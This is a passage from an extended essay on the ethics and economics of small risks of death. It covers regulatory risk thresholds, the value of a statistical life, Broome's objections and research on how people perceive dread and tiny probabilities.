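Each of our ten million residents faces one micromort a year, which is on the boundary between Britain's broadly acceptable and tolerable bands and twice the NRC's goal for reactor accidents. Over 70 years, a resident's risk is about 70 times the level at which the EPA would start to consider stricter standards if it treated deaths from the plant as it treats cancers from air pollution. Unlike the societal limits, these comparisons don't depend on whether the deaths would happen separately or all at once.

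| Limit | Independent version (about ten separate deaths a year) | Correlated version (one explosion kills ten million) |
|---|---|---|
| British bands for individual risk | On the lower line | On the lower line |
| British criterion for 50 or more deaths | Does not apply to separate deaths | Passes, at a 200th of the permitted frequency |
| British line extended to ten million deaths | Does not apply | Fails, at 1,000 times the permitted frequency |
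| Dutch formula extended to ten million deaths | Does not apply | Fails, at 100 billion times the permitted frequency |

The explosion passes the British criterion because the criterion treats ten million deaths the same as 50. Regulators designed these limits for accidents at a single site, and applying them to the loss of a whole city gives answers that differ by a factor of 20 trillion. Choosing among those answers requires deciding how much worse ten million deaths are than 50, which the original limits don't determine.

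In the independent version, the plant kills about ten people every year, but no societal limit applies because they die separately. If the town had a billion residents with the same individual risk, about a thousand would die each year and the plant would still be in the same band.

Whether a hazard meets a societal limit can also depend on how officials divide it, as with the exploding tanks in 1,000 neighborhoods. Each tank easily passes the British criterion on its own, but if the tanks are judged as a single site, they have about a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 10,000, five times what the criterion allows. Nicholls points out that the published criteria are maximums for all hazards together, so an analyst judging a single accident scenario needs a stricter target. This is the right correction, but someone must still decide which tanks belong to the same site, just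 as someone had to decide which chimneys belonged to the same plant.

Uneven exposure is less of a problem. The plant's close neighbors face a risk of 50 micromorts a year, or 1 in 20,000, which is half the British limit for the public. The plant could run, but its operators would have to look for reasonably practicable ways to reduce the neighbors' risk.

### Where a risk stops counting

Few of these limits match the threshold rule on both sides of the line. The FDA's limit for animal drugs matches it only below the line, where the law treats the residue as nonexistent and the agency doesn't consider whether farmers could avoid it cheaply. Above the line, the law forbids the drug, so the FDA doesn't weigh the risk against the drug's benefits. OSHA's limit also matches the rule below the line, since the agency has no authority to regulate an insignificant risk. Above the line, OSHA must reduce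 the risk as far as is feasible even if the cost exceeds the benefit, so a worker's complaint about a significant risk counts for more than *p* × *L*.

The EPA's threshold for air pollutants only determines whether the agency considers further regulation. Even when emissions are below it, the industry must already meet standards based on available technology. The EPA's starting point for waste sites has a similar role when the risk is between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000, where officials consider the circumstances of each site. Below 1 in 1,000,000, the EPA requires no cleanup, so it gives the remaining risk no weight.

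These uses need different defenses. Adler's moral objection to ignoring small risks applies directly to a limit that gives them zero weight. A limit used only to choose which hazards officials study first needs the practical defense we considered earlier, that the work it saves outweighs the mistakes it causes.

Britain's lower line is less like a zero-weight threshold than its name suggests. Inspectors use it to decide where to spend their time, but operators must still take reasonably practicable precautions against risks below it. British law would require the plant's operators to remove the residents' risk if they could do so as cheaply as in option B of our first comparison, even if the risk were somewhat below the line.

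## Putting a price on small chances of death

When British operators argue that a precaution would cost too much, they and their inspectors have to compare money with a chance of death. Economists do this with a figure called the value of a statistical life (VSL). If 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, and each would pay $100 to remove it, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Their VSL is therefore $10 million.

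Each of these people has said that ten micromorts are worth $100 to her, or $10 apiece. Her VSL is a million times that, or $10 million. Howard's man, who would accept an extra micromort for a few dollars, had a VSL of a few million dollars. None of them has put a price on her own life, because a VSL is a rate, like a speed. Someone can have a VSL of $10 million without having that much money, just as she can drive at 60 miles an hour for only a few minutes.

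### From utility to dollars

Analysts once valued a life by the earnings lost when someone died, which gave retired people's lives almost no value. In a 1968 essay, the American economist Thomas Schelling argued that analysts should instead ask what a reduction in risk is worth to the people who would benefit from it. The British economist Michael Jones-Lee helped work out the mathematics of this approach in the 1970s.

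Let *p* be a woman's chance of dying this year and *w* the money she has. Living with that money has a utility of *u*(*w*) for her, and dying and leaving it to her heirs has a utility of *v*(*w*). Her expected utility is

(1 − *p*) × *u*(*w*) + *p* × *v*(*w*).

If *p* rises slightly, she loses the gap between living and dying, *u*(*w*) − *v*(*w*), multiplied by the rise. An extra dollar gains her (1 − *p*) × *u*′(*w*) + *p* × *v*′(*w*), where *u*′ and *v*′ are what the dollar adds to her utility if she lives and if she dies. Dividing the gap by the gain from a dollar gives the rate at which she would trade money for safety:

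VSL = [*u*(*w*) − *v*(*w*)] ÷ [(1 − *p*) × *u*′(*w*) + *p* × *v*′(*w*)].

Suppose a woman assigns a utility of 1,000,000 to living and 0 to dying, and an extra dollar adds 0.1 if she lives and nothing if she dies. As long as her chance of death, *p*, is small, her value of a statistical life (VSL) is about 1,000,000 ÷ 0.1, or $10 million. A richer woman might value her life just as much but gain only 0.05 from an extra dollar. Her VSL would be $20 million, solely because an extra dollar is worth less to her.

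Linnerooth's *The Value of Human Life* reviews four economic models of this general kind. All of them assume that people know and can control their chance of dying early, which is often untrue of the people whose choices economists study.

### Wages and surveys

One way to estimate a VSL is to look at how much more employers pay for dangerous work. If two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 100 micromorts and pays an extra $1,000 a year, the workers who take the riskier job accept $10 per micromort, so their VSL is $10 million.

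Jobs that differ in danger usually differ in other ways too. Dangerous work may also be noisy, dirty or far from home, and part of the extra pay may make up for that. People who mind danger less than others are more likely to take such jobs, so a VSL based on their pay may be too low for everyone else. Workers who don't know how dangerous a job is can't demand pay that matches the risk.

Publication bias adds another error. Suppose the true premium for those 100 micromorts is $1,000, and five studies estimate it at −$500, $0, $1,000, $2,000 and $2,500, which average to the true figure. A finding that danger lowers pay, or makes no difference to it, looks like a mistake, so researchers may never publish it. If the first two studies go unpublished, the other three average about $1,830, which raises the estimated VSL from $10 million to over $18 million. Reviews of the wage studies have found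 signs of this bias.

The alternative is to ask people what they would pay to reduce a risk. For small risks, the amount should be roughly proportional to the reduction, so someone who would pay $100 to remove ten micromorts should pay about $200 to remove 20. In surveys, people's answers often rise by much less than that. James Hammitt and John Graham studied this mismatch in an EPA-funded project from 1996 to 1999, and the project's description calls it one of the most significant ways in which survey values violate economic theory.

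If people say they would pay $100 whether the reduction is one micromort or ten, the first question gives a VSL of $100 million and the second gives $10 million, so the estimate depends on which reduction the survey's writer chose. Their answers may show that they care about safety without showing how much any particular amount of it is worth to them.

HM Treasury's guidance, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), accordingly tells British officials to use surveys only when they have no robust evidence from people's actual choices. Yet Britain's willingness-to-pay method for valuing road deaths has not changed since 1997, according to TRL's *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road*.

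### The official prices

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a VSL of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department raises the figure for inflation and growth in real incomes, so part of the increase reflects Americans having more money to spend on safety. Other agencies also use the figure. *Best Practices for the Treatment of a Statistical Life* (Houser and Sunstein, 2024) reported that the Department of Homeland Security was using it.

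In Britain, HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* puts the cost of a fatal injury at work at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, which is less than a quarter of the American figure at recent exchange rates. Of the British total, £1,694,000 represents the loss of life itself, and the rest covers financial costs such as lost output and health care. Income explains part of the gap between the two countries, but the gap is much too large for income alone to explain, so differences in method must account for much of it.

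British officials use a "value of a prevented fatality" for road schemes and other projects that change people's risk of death. The Treasury says this is the value of a small change in risk and "is not the value of a life." It also warns that leaving safety without a price "would effectively treat human safety as having zero value."

In a January 12, 2026 analysis of a rule on gas-burning turbines, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said it would no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles, according to *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026), from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. Long-term exposure to both pollutants can cause early death. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reports that the change will apply to every proposal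 from the agency's air office.

The headline slightly overstates the policy. The EPA says it will keep measuring changes in emissions and may price their effects again once it trusts its models enough (Carrier Management, 2026). But a measurement in tons of soot doesn't give officials a number of deaths, and they can't subtract it from a cost in dollars. *EPA Tightens NOx Standards for New Stationary Combustion Turbines*, a summary by the law firm Taft, says that the formal economic analysis of the turbine rule covered only what companies would spend or save.

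The EPA argued that its earlier figures gave the public "a false sense of precision", especially now that emissions have fallen and their effects are harder to measure. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* quotes this argument and objects that the agency is attacking peer-reviewed methods it has used for decades.

The EPA has a point about low doses, since estimates of their harm depend on how scientists extrapolate from higher ones. But that uncertainty is a reason to give a range. The toxicologists in our example were 90 percent confident that the plant's fumes were harmless and 10 percent confident that they would kill about 100 people a year. At the American price, the harm is either nothing or $1.42 billion a year, with an average of $142 million. An analyst can report all three numbers. If she reports none of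 them and lists only the cost of filters, the filters look like a pure loss, just as they would if she were certain the fumes were harmless.

### Pricing the plant

The $142 million also applies to the original plant, which exposes each of ten million residents to one micromort a year.

| Price used | Each resident's risk, per year | Whole town's risk, per year |
|---|---|---|
| $14.2 million per expected death (US Department of Transportation) | $14.20 | $142 million |
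| £2.264 million per expected death (HSE) | £2.26 | £22.6 million |

Earlier, we valued the plant's cheap power at 3 a year for each resident, on a scale where a death counts as 1,000,000. One unit is one micromort, so at the American price the power is worth $42.60 a year to her. The first filter costs her 1, or $14.20, and removes a risk worth $11.36, so an analyst using the VSL would reject it. To reject it, British operators would also have to show that its cost was grossly disproportionate.

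The analyst first multiplies the VSL by each person's chance of death, which is proportional discounting in dollars. She then adds up the results for everyone, which is the step contractualists reject. The total is $142 million for both the independent and correlated versions of the plant.

Whether the second step matters depends on who pays. Suppose $100 million a year would eliminate the plant's risk. If each resident pays $10 for safety worth $14.20 to her, everyone gains, and the spending is justified without adding up benefits across people. If 100 shareholders pay $1 million each instead, the total cost and benefit are the same, so an analyst using the VSL still approves. But a shareholder's complaint about losing $1 million is far stronger than a resident's complaint about a risk worth $14.20, so the spending fails under pairwise comparison. Many people would agree with the analyst,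 at least if the shareholders profit from the plant. They would find it harder to agree if 100 ordinary families, chosen at random, had to pay $1 million each.

### When the risk is large

Someone who would accept $10 for one micromort would not accept $10 million for certain death. The formula for the VSL explains why. As *p* rises, an extra dollar becomes less valuable to her, because she is less likely to be alive to spend it. *How to value a person's life* points out that compensation therefore has to rise faster than the risk.

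We can see how fast by returning to the woman who gets 1,000,000 from living, 0.1 from each extra dollar if she lives, and nothing if she dies. If she starts with no risk and every further dollar is worth the same to her, the payment that makes up for an added risk *p* is $10 million × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

| Added chance of death | VSL multiplied by the chance | Payment she would need |
|---|---|---|
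| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 | $10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $10,010 |
| 1 in 10 | $1 million | $1.1 million |
| 1 in 2 | $5 million | $10 million |
| 9 in 10 | $9 million | $90 million |
| Certain | $10 million | No sum is enough |

The VSL works well up to about 1 in 1,000, which is also where Howard stopped using micromorts. At higher risks, the table still understates the problem, since a person's tenth million improves her life less than her first. Howard's man has a five-in-six chance of surviving Russian roulette, so the money would have to make his life more than 20 percent better to justify the risk. If no amount could do that, it makes sense for him to refuse at any price.

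The amount a person would pay to avoid a risk is limited by what she owns. Someone with $500,000 can't pay $5 million to avoid a 1 in 2 chance of death, however much she wants to live. A risk can also be priced by how much she would demand to accept it, which has no such limit. The two methods agree about one micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death, but give completely different answers when the victim is known. She would pay everything she owns to avoid certain death, while no finite sum would persuade her to accept it.

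Gould and Thaler found that this can make people's choices before an illness conflict with their choices after it. A cautious person may refuse fairly priced insurance for treatment of a fatal disease, even though she plans to pay for the treatment if she gets the disease. The premium comes out of money she expects to enjoy, but if she is dying, money she doesn't spend on treatment may be of no use to her. The same conflict arises for a whole society, even when it knows in advance how many people will fall ill.

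Officials usually don't apply the VSL to known victims. The Treasury says its values are not for emergencies or rescues, and an early article, *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs*, excludes a coal miner trapped by a cave-in. So Frick's mine owners can't use the VSL alone to decide whether to rescue Jones or make the mine safer for everyone else.

### Broome's sealed box

The philosopher John Broome thinks setting known victims aside hides a mistake. In *Trying to Value a Life*, Broome (1978) described a government project whose victims' names are in a sealed box. Forty years later, Rüger imagined a computer failure that hid the names of a vaccine's victims.

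He was criticizing a common justification for cost–benefit analysis. On this view, we should ask everyone who would lose from a project how much money would fully compensate them, and everyone who would gain how much they would pay for it. The project passes the test if the second total is larger, because the gainers could then compensate the losers and still be better off. Money is no use to a dead person, so if we ignore what she leaves to her heirs, no sum could compensate her for her death. No project that kills someone could then pass the test, even if it spared millions of people great suffering. The economist E. J. Mishan tried to avoid this by asking people what they would accept for the *risk* of death, which is a finite amount.

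Suppose the project will kill one of a million people, and each would accept $10 for her one-in-a-million risk of death. The project's cost is then $10 million. But if the victim's identity is revealed beforehand, she will refuse any sum, and the cost becomes infinite. It is hard to believe that the project is acceptable only while nobody knows who will die.

Broome adds several cases that make this harder to accept. In one, the names of the people who will die are due tomorrow, so the government can approve the project only if it does so today. In another, the government already knows the names but keeps them secret, which lets it compensate everyone cheaply. Mishan's method also ranks a project that kills a thousand unknown people above one that kills a single known person. And if people treat a 1 in 10 million chance of death as no chance at all, a country of 50 million could kill five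 of its people at no cost.

He concludes that what people accept before they know whether they will die is "worthless" as a measure of what a death costs. The person who will die has an interest in refusing every offer, but she doesn't know she is the one. The government doesn't know who she is either, but it knows that someone will die.

This last point limits the argument to cases like the independent version of our plant. In the correlated version, the government has no such knowledge, because there will probably be no victim.

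Jones-Lee published a reply the following year under the subtitle *Why Broome Does Not Sweep Clean*. One obvious answer to Broome is that the infinite price comes from asking what a victim would accept as compensation. If we ask what she would pay, the price is finite even after somebody opens the box. Broome thought this approach was coherent for a utilitarian who can make sense of the utility of being dead, but he saw no real possibility of using it in practice.

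Broome denied that life is infinitely valuable. If no number of roses could make up for a day of rain, that would show that roses are a poor measure of a dry day's value, not that the value is infinite. In his view, money is a poor measure of the value of life in the same way. A compensation test can show that a project is good if nobody loses, but a project that fails the test isn't necessarily bad.

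Someone who accepts Frick's argument for Vaccine 2 can answer more directly that the price only has to match what each resident would choose for herself beforehand, and doesn't have to compensate the person who dies. Like Frick's argument, this answer is weak when officials could easily find out who the victims are. A government can't use it to justify keeping the box shut to avoid the expense of opening it.

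Broome's later work keeps one half of his argument and changes the other. Broome (2024), in *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, still denies that an unknown victim's death matters less, but he now uses a finite price. He imagines *n* people who are alike in every way that affects the value of their lives, and a threat that will kill one of them at random. Each of the *n* possible deaths is equally bad and has a probability of 1/*n*, so the expected loss is

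(1/*n*) × *n* × (the badness of one death) = the badness of one death.

Society should therefore spend as much to stop this threat as to stop one aimed at a known person. Broome concludes that officials are wrong to say they value only risks, because anyone who puts a value on a risk of death thereby puts a value on a death.

One objection is that if we could stop only one of these two threats, it would seem fairer to save the known person and let everyone share the remaining risk. Broome agrees that this would be fairer, but he treats fairness as separate from how much good an action does. So he can give the two deaths the same price and still have a reason to save the known person first.

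### Cheaper lives for the poor

Because the VSL depends on what a dollar is worth to someone, it is lower for poor people than for rich people with equally good lives. In 1995, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change suggested that a country's VSL was roughly proportional to its income. According to Broome, a group of poor countries objected to the implication that one American life was worth about 20 Indian lives, and after months of argument the panel changed its summary for policymakers. The economists responsible said they had only been reporting what people were willing to pay, and had allowed for adjusting the figures before using them to make policy.

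The EPA made no such adjustment in its 2023 estimate of the harm done by carbon emissions. Deaths made up more than half of that estimate, and each Swiss death counted about as much as 20 Bangladeshi ones. The agency defended its method with the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, under which a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Broome objects with the example of a rich man who finds that a poor man's hovel spoils his view. The rich man would pay enough to make the poor man happy to move somewhere worse, so under the criterion moving him is an improvement even if he gets nothing.

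Within the United States, the EPA uses the same value for everyone. This can hurt poor people who have to pay for their own safety, even though it sounds fairer. Suppose a town has two residents, each facing one micromort. One has the median income and would pay $10 to remove her risk, while the other has half that income and would pay $5. A device would protect both, at a cost of $7 each.

| Method | Richer resident | Poorer resident | Total | Buy the device? |
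|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each would pay | +$3 | −$2 | +$1 | Yes |
| One average value of $7.50 | +$0.50 | +$0.50 | +$1 | Yes |
| What each would pay, with a weight of 2.38 for the poorer resident | +$3 | −$4.76 | −$1.76 | No |

The average value makes the poorer resident appear to gain, although she would rather have kept her $7. The last row applies distributional weights, which count her dollars for more because each one matters more to her. Adler, whose objections to thresholds we considered earlier, also recommends these weights. Whether they favor buying the device depends on who pays for it. If the richer resident paid the whole $14, she would lose $4 and the poorer resident would gain $5, or $11.90 after weighting, so the device would be well worth buying.

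The weight of 2.38 comes from a formula in the British Treasury's guidance, which divides the national median income by the group's median income and raises the result to a fixed power. The Treasury lowered that power from 1.3 to 1.25 on October 28, 2026, according to Coverdale (2026) in *greenbook*. With a power of 1, the weights would cancel the difference in what our two residents would pay for safety. At 1.25, the poorer resident's micromort counts for $11.90 and the richer one's for $10.

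Broome would choose the weights differently. He looks for something that does everyone about the same amount of good, then sets each person's weight so that it has the same value for everyone. He prefers a year of healthy life to a saved life, because saving a life means extending it, and some people have much longer to live than others. He admits that this is only an approximation.

American regulators have changed position on whether young people's lives should count for more. In 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission set the value of a statistical life (VSL) for children at twice the adult figure, or up to about $26 million. PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports that the commission withdrew the policy on February 24, 2026, and returned to one value for all ages. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites the economist Kip Viscusi, who had said there was "no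 sound rationale" for the commission's approach.

Ignoring age altogether is hard to justify, though the multiple of two may well have been hard to justify too. With a single VSL for all ages, the loss is $14.2 million both for the frail resident whom the plant's fumes kill a few months early and for a newborn who would have lived to 79. Contractualists would say the newborn has a much stronger complaint, because she loses far more.

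## How people judge tiny and dreaded risks

If people misjudge small risks, a value of a statistical life (VSL) based on their choices or survey answers is wrong too. Planners can make the same mistakes when they compare complaints, and so can philosophers when they consult their intuitions about thought experiments such as the roulette wheel in the sky. Psychologists have studied these judgments since the 1970s and still disagree about how many are mistaken.

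### Dread and the unknown

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) surveyed 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, about 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Some judged the risk of dying from each one and others judged its benefit to society, giving the lowest item a score of 10 and scoring the rest in proportion. Everyone then rated all 30 on nine scales, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers.

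Many of the scales rose and fell together, so two combined scores, or factors, accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in the average ratings. *Dread risk* is high for hazards that people fear at a gut level and that are likely to kill, often many people at once. *Unknown risk* is high for new hazards with delayed effects that neither scientists nor the people exposed understand well. Paul Slovic used these factors in *Perception of risk* (1987) to explain why the public and experts disagree. The League's members ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items, while a group of experts, whose rankings followed yearly deaths more closely, ranked it 20th.

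Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the survey with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The order of the 30 items had hardly changed, with rank correlations of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. Two factors similar to the original ones captured 84 percent of the variation. Dread had become more important, and nuclear power had fallen from an outlier on both factors to tenth place on unknown risk.

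Other results did not hold up. In 1978, people wanted larger reductions in the risks they considered greater, but in 2013 they did not. Handguns, for example, had the highest risk score in 2013, yet participants on average found that level of risk about acceptable. People in 2013 also did not fear the unknown, and tended to give higher risk scores to activities with better-known dangers, such as smoking and fire fighting. That finding may not be reliable, because it rests on the average ratings of only 30 activities. The averages also don't show how much individual judgments differed.

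Neither survey found much relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit. But different people rated risk and benefit, so the surveys could not show whether one person's dislike of a technology affects both of her judgments. In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated an experiment designed to test this and confirmed that people judge what feels risky to be less beneficial. If every technology a person considers dangerous also seems useless to her, one feeling may be behind both opinions.

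### Shocks, cash and arsenic

None of the nine scales covered how likely the harm was. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people who feel strongly about an outcome often give little thought to its likelihood, which he calls probability neglect. His main example in *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) comes from *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid taking part in a hypothetical experiment that might cost them $20 or give them a short, painful but harmless electric shock.

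| Chance of the bad outcome | Median payment to avoid losing $20 | Median payment to avoid the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $1 | $7 |
| 99 percent | $18 | $10 |

When the chance of a cash loss rose 99-fold, the payment to avoid it rose 18-fold, but when the chance of a shock rose by the same factor, the payment rose by less than half. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, discuss a similar pattern in the bodily reactions of people who waited through a countdown for a painful shock. Their agitation increased with the strength of the shock but not with its likelihood.

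One difficulty is that a shock and a $20 loss may not be equally bad. Makani and Spaniol (2024) describe a better design by Thorsten Pachur and colleagues, who first asked Swiss students how much they would pay to avoid side effects such as memory loss or diarrhea. The researchers then used each student's answers to set the sums of money in the comparison. Makani and Spaniol count this among several studies in which people made worse decisions when outcomes were emotional.

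Other evidence is less favorable. Rottenstreich and Hsee had also found that people preferred cash to a film star's kiss when they were certain to get their choice, but preferred the kiss when the chance was small. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) retested the idea behind this result in *Many Labs 2* and found a tiny effect in the opposite direction, according to FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. That test concerned attractive prizes, not shocks. But *A shocking experiment*, which gave volunteers real shocks, found that they weighted probabilities much as people in earlier studies had done for money.

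In an experiment, Sunstein asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000. Half the students read only that it was cancer, while the others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". The table gives the average payment, with the median in brackets.

| Risk removed | Plain description | Gruesome description |
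|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 ($25) | $133 ($100) |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194 ($100) | $241 ($100) |

A tenfold increase in risk raised the average payment by 173 percent with the plain description and 81 percent with the gruesome one. This is the pattern Sunstein predicted, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. The answer sheet may also have made students seem less sensitive to the size of the risk than they were. Its highest option was "$800 or more", so a student who would pay $100 to remove the smaller risk could not specify $1,000 for the larger one.

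Even with the plain description, the payments rose much less than the risk did. Sunstein cites other work in which people offered about the same for insurance whether the chance of a loss was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. The evidence that people are insensitive to differences among small probabilities is therefore stronger than the evidence that emotion increases this insensitivity. People can check themselves for this mistake by imagining that the stated chance is a hundred times smaller, because if the risk feels no different, they were reacting to the outcome rather than the chance.

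### Too much weight or none

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, published in 1979, describes how people actually choose between gambles. It replaces each probability *p* with a weight *w*(*p*), which is too high for small chances and too low for large ones. In the version they published in 1992, the weight for a loss is

*w*(*p*) = *p*^0.69 ÷ [*p*^0.69 + (1 − *p*)^0.69]^(1/0.69).

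| Chance of the loss | Weight | Weight divided by the chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.000072 | 72 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0084 | 8.4 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.040 | 4.0 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| 99 in 100 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formula to gambles with chances of 1 percent or more, so the figures for smaller chances are extrapolations. Even if we accept those figures, a plant resident's one-micromort complaint would weigh 72 millionths as much as a complaint about certain death. The worker's complaint about losing a leg would still be almost 1,400 times as strong as the resident's.

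The formula also explains why people value certainty so highly. Cutting a risk from 1 percent to zero reduces its weight by 0.040, while cutting it from 4 percent to 3 percent reduces its weight by only about 0.016. Both cuts lower the risk by one percentage point, but the cut that eliminates the risk seems worth about two and a half times as much.

In a replication led by the psychologist Kai Ruggeri, more than 4,000 people in 19 countries answered the questions from the 1979 study, such as whether they would rather have $3,000 for certain or an 80 percent chance of $4,000. The theory held up well, according to IPS News' *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020). All the questions were about money, so the result provides little evidence about how people judge very small chances of death.

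Kahneman and Tversky thought that people would either ignore tiny chances or give them too much weight. Experiments on insurance show both reactions. Sunstein reports that people will pay little or nothing to insure against a loss that is unlikely enough, but will pay far more than the expected loss once its probability rises above some level. In another study, 90 percent of people said they wouldn't wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. That chance is a quarter of a micromort per trip, or 1 percent over 40,000 trips.

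Many people seem to sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe", in line with the threshold rule, though they often overreact to risks above the threshold. Sunstein thinks an individual can sensibly ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, since she has little information and many other things to think about. An official deciding for 200 million people can't ignore it, because about 400 of them would die. When a risk seems negligible, it is useful to check that impression by calculating the risk over a lifetime or across everyone exposed to it.

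### Driving instead of flying

Fear of one risk can lead people into a larger one. After terrorists crashed four airliners on September 11, 2001, many Americans stopped flying. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with deaths in the same months of earlier years. He estimated that 353 people had died because travelers drove instead of flying, more than the number of passengers killed on the four planes. In a 2006 article that covered a full year, he estimated about 1,500 such deaths.

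Su, Tran and colleagues (2009) reanalyzed the three months after the 9/11 attacks in *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*. They found no significant national increase in driving or road deaths. Deaths did rise in the Northeast, close to the attacks, and the researchers suggested that stress had made people drive worse. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012) replied in *9/11, Act II* that deaths had risen most where driving had. They found that driving had risen most where there were plenty of highways and cars, and that nearness to New York mattered less.

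The number of extra deaths is hard to estimate because about 42,000 people died on American roads in a normal year, so even 1,500 more would be an increase of less than 4 percent. A slightly different assumption about how many people would have died anyway can change the estimate a lot. The claim that fear caused some extra deaths is more plausible than any specific count of them. Su and colleagues also think fear and stress killed people, but by making them worse drivers.

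People who avoided planes that autumn may have been rational, because nobody knew whether more attacks were coming and the past safety of flying was a poor guide to the next month. If they made a mistake, it was judging the safety of flying without comparing it with driving. Governments can make a similar mistake. Zeckhauser and Sunstein argue that officials are prone to "action bias", especially when they can get credit for responding to a frightening but unlikely danger.

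### A hundred deaths at once

Regulators in some countries set much stricter limits on how often large accidents may happen than the death tolls alone would justify, partly because they assume the public dreads these accidents more. The surveys partly support this assumption. Hazards that can kill many people at once score high on dread, and *Perception of risk* reports that people want stricter regulation of hazards with high dread scores. But in the 2013 survey, the number of people a hazard could kill at once did not significantly predict how risky people thought it was after Fox-Glassman and Weber controlled for the other eight scales.

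Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) argued in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* that no formula based on the number of deaths could predict how people react to a disaster. They thought people respond to what an accident implies about future accidents. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm if everyone understands how trains crash, while a small accident at a new kind of plant may cause great alarm because it suggests that such plants are more dangerous than anyone thought.

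This kind of reaction does not depend on giving extra weight to deaths that happen together. If one of our plants exploded, residents near every similar plant would have good reason to doubt the 1 in 1,000,000 estimate. Under proportional discounting, their complaints would grow stronger as the estimate rose.

In *Scale and Context Effects in the Valuation of Transport Safety*, a study for the London Underground, Jones-Lee and Loomes (1995) asked people more directly about these risks. Most respondents did not think it more important to prevent a given number of deaths in one large accident than the same number in separate accidents. But respondents valued preventing a death on the Underground about 50 percent more than preventing one on the road, largely because passengers have little control over their safety and depend on others for it.

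The evidence that people will pay more to prevent some *kinds* of death is stronger than the evidence that they will pay more to prevent deaths that happen together. Even so, the premium for particular kinds of death varies a good deal. Chilton, Covey and colleagues (2002), in *Public Perceptions of Risk and Preference-Based Values of Safety*, found much smaller differences between the values people place on preventing road, rail and fire deaths than earlier work had suggested. But in 2001 HSE doubled the value it places on preventing a death from cancer.

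### Are people making a mistake?

Slovic thinks the public's idea of risk is richer than the experts'. People care whether they chose a risk, whether they can control it, and whether those exposed to it also get the benefits. A count of expected deaths leaves all of this out. He thinks experts and the public can learn from each other.

Sunstein calls this the theory of "rival rationality" and accepts part of it. He agrees that governments should be especially concerned about risks that fall mainly on poor people, and that a painful death may be worse than a quick one. But he thinks people are often just neglecting probability when they worry more than experts do about sharks, nuclear power or terrorism, and that nobody's values can justify treating a 1 percent chance of harm almost like a 99 percent chance.

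We can separate the two explanations by asking how a person's concern changes with the probability. Suppose a resident thinks a risk imposed without her consent is twice as bad as one she chooses. Her complaint is then 2 × *p* × *L*, which still grows tenfold when *p* does. A concern about control or fairness can multiply the complaint, as the 50 percent premium on the Underground does, but it can't explain why people would pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a shock and only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance.

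Sunstein is therefore right that lay judgment contains errors that moral concern doesn't explain, but that doesn't make the experts' measure the right one. He describes experts as mainly concerned with the number of lives at stake. Someone who lives near the plant may understand the probabilities perfectly and still object that she bears an unfair share of the risk, and counting the lives correctly doesn't address that objection.

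Some of the concerns Slovic lists don't depend on the size of the risk. A resident may object that nobody asked her before building the plant, and she could object just as much if her risk were half as large. Her complaint is about how officials treated her, and it should be kept separate from the estimate of her chance of dying. Otherwise, she can express it only by insisting that the plant is more dangerous than it is.

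### Fear as a harm of its own

There is another way to explain the shock experiment without supposing that people ignored the probability. They may have wanted to avoid the fear of waiting for the shock as well as the shock itself. Suppose someone would pay *F* to avoid the fear, however likely the shock was, and *S* to avoid the shock if it were certain. Then she would pay *F* + *p* × *S* altogether:

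- For the shock, payments of $7 and $10 give *F* ≈ $6.97 and *S* ≈ $3.06.
- For the cash, payments of $1 and $18 give *F* ≈ $0.83 and *S* ≈ $17.35.

On this reading, the fear of a shock counted for more than twice as much as the shock itself, while the prospect of losing $20 caused hardly any fear. Sunstein's arsenic figures fit the same formula surprisingly well. With the plain description, the average payments amount to a fixed $58 plus about $14 for each one-in-a-million chance of cancer. The gruesome description roughly doubled the fixed part, to $121, but hardly changed the amount added for each one-in-a-million chance, which was about $12.

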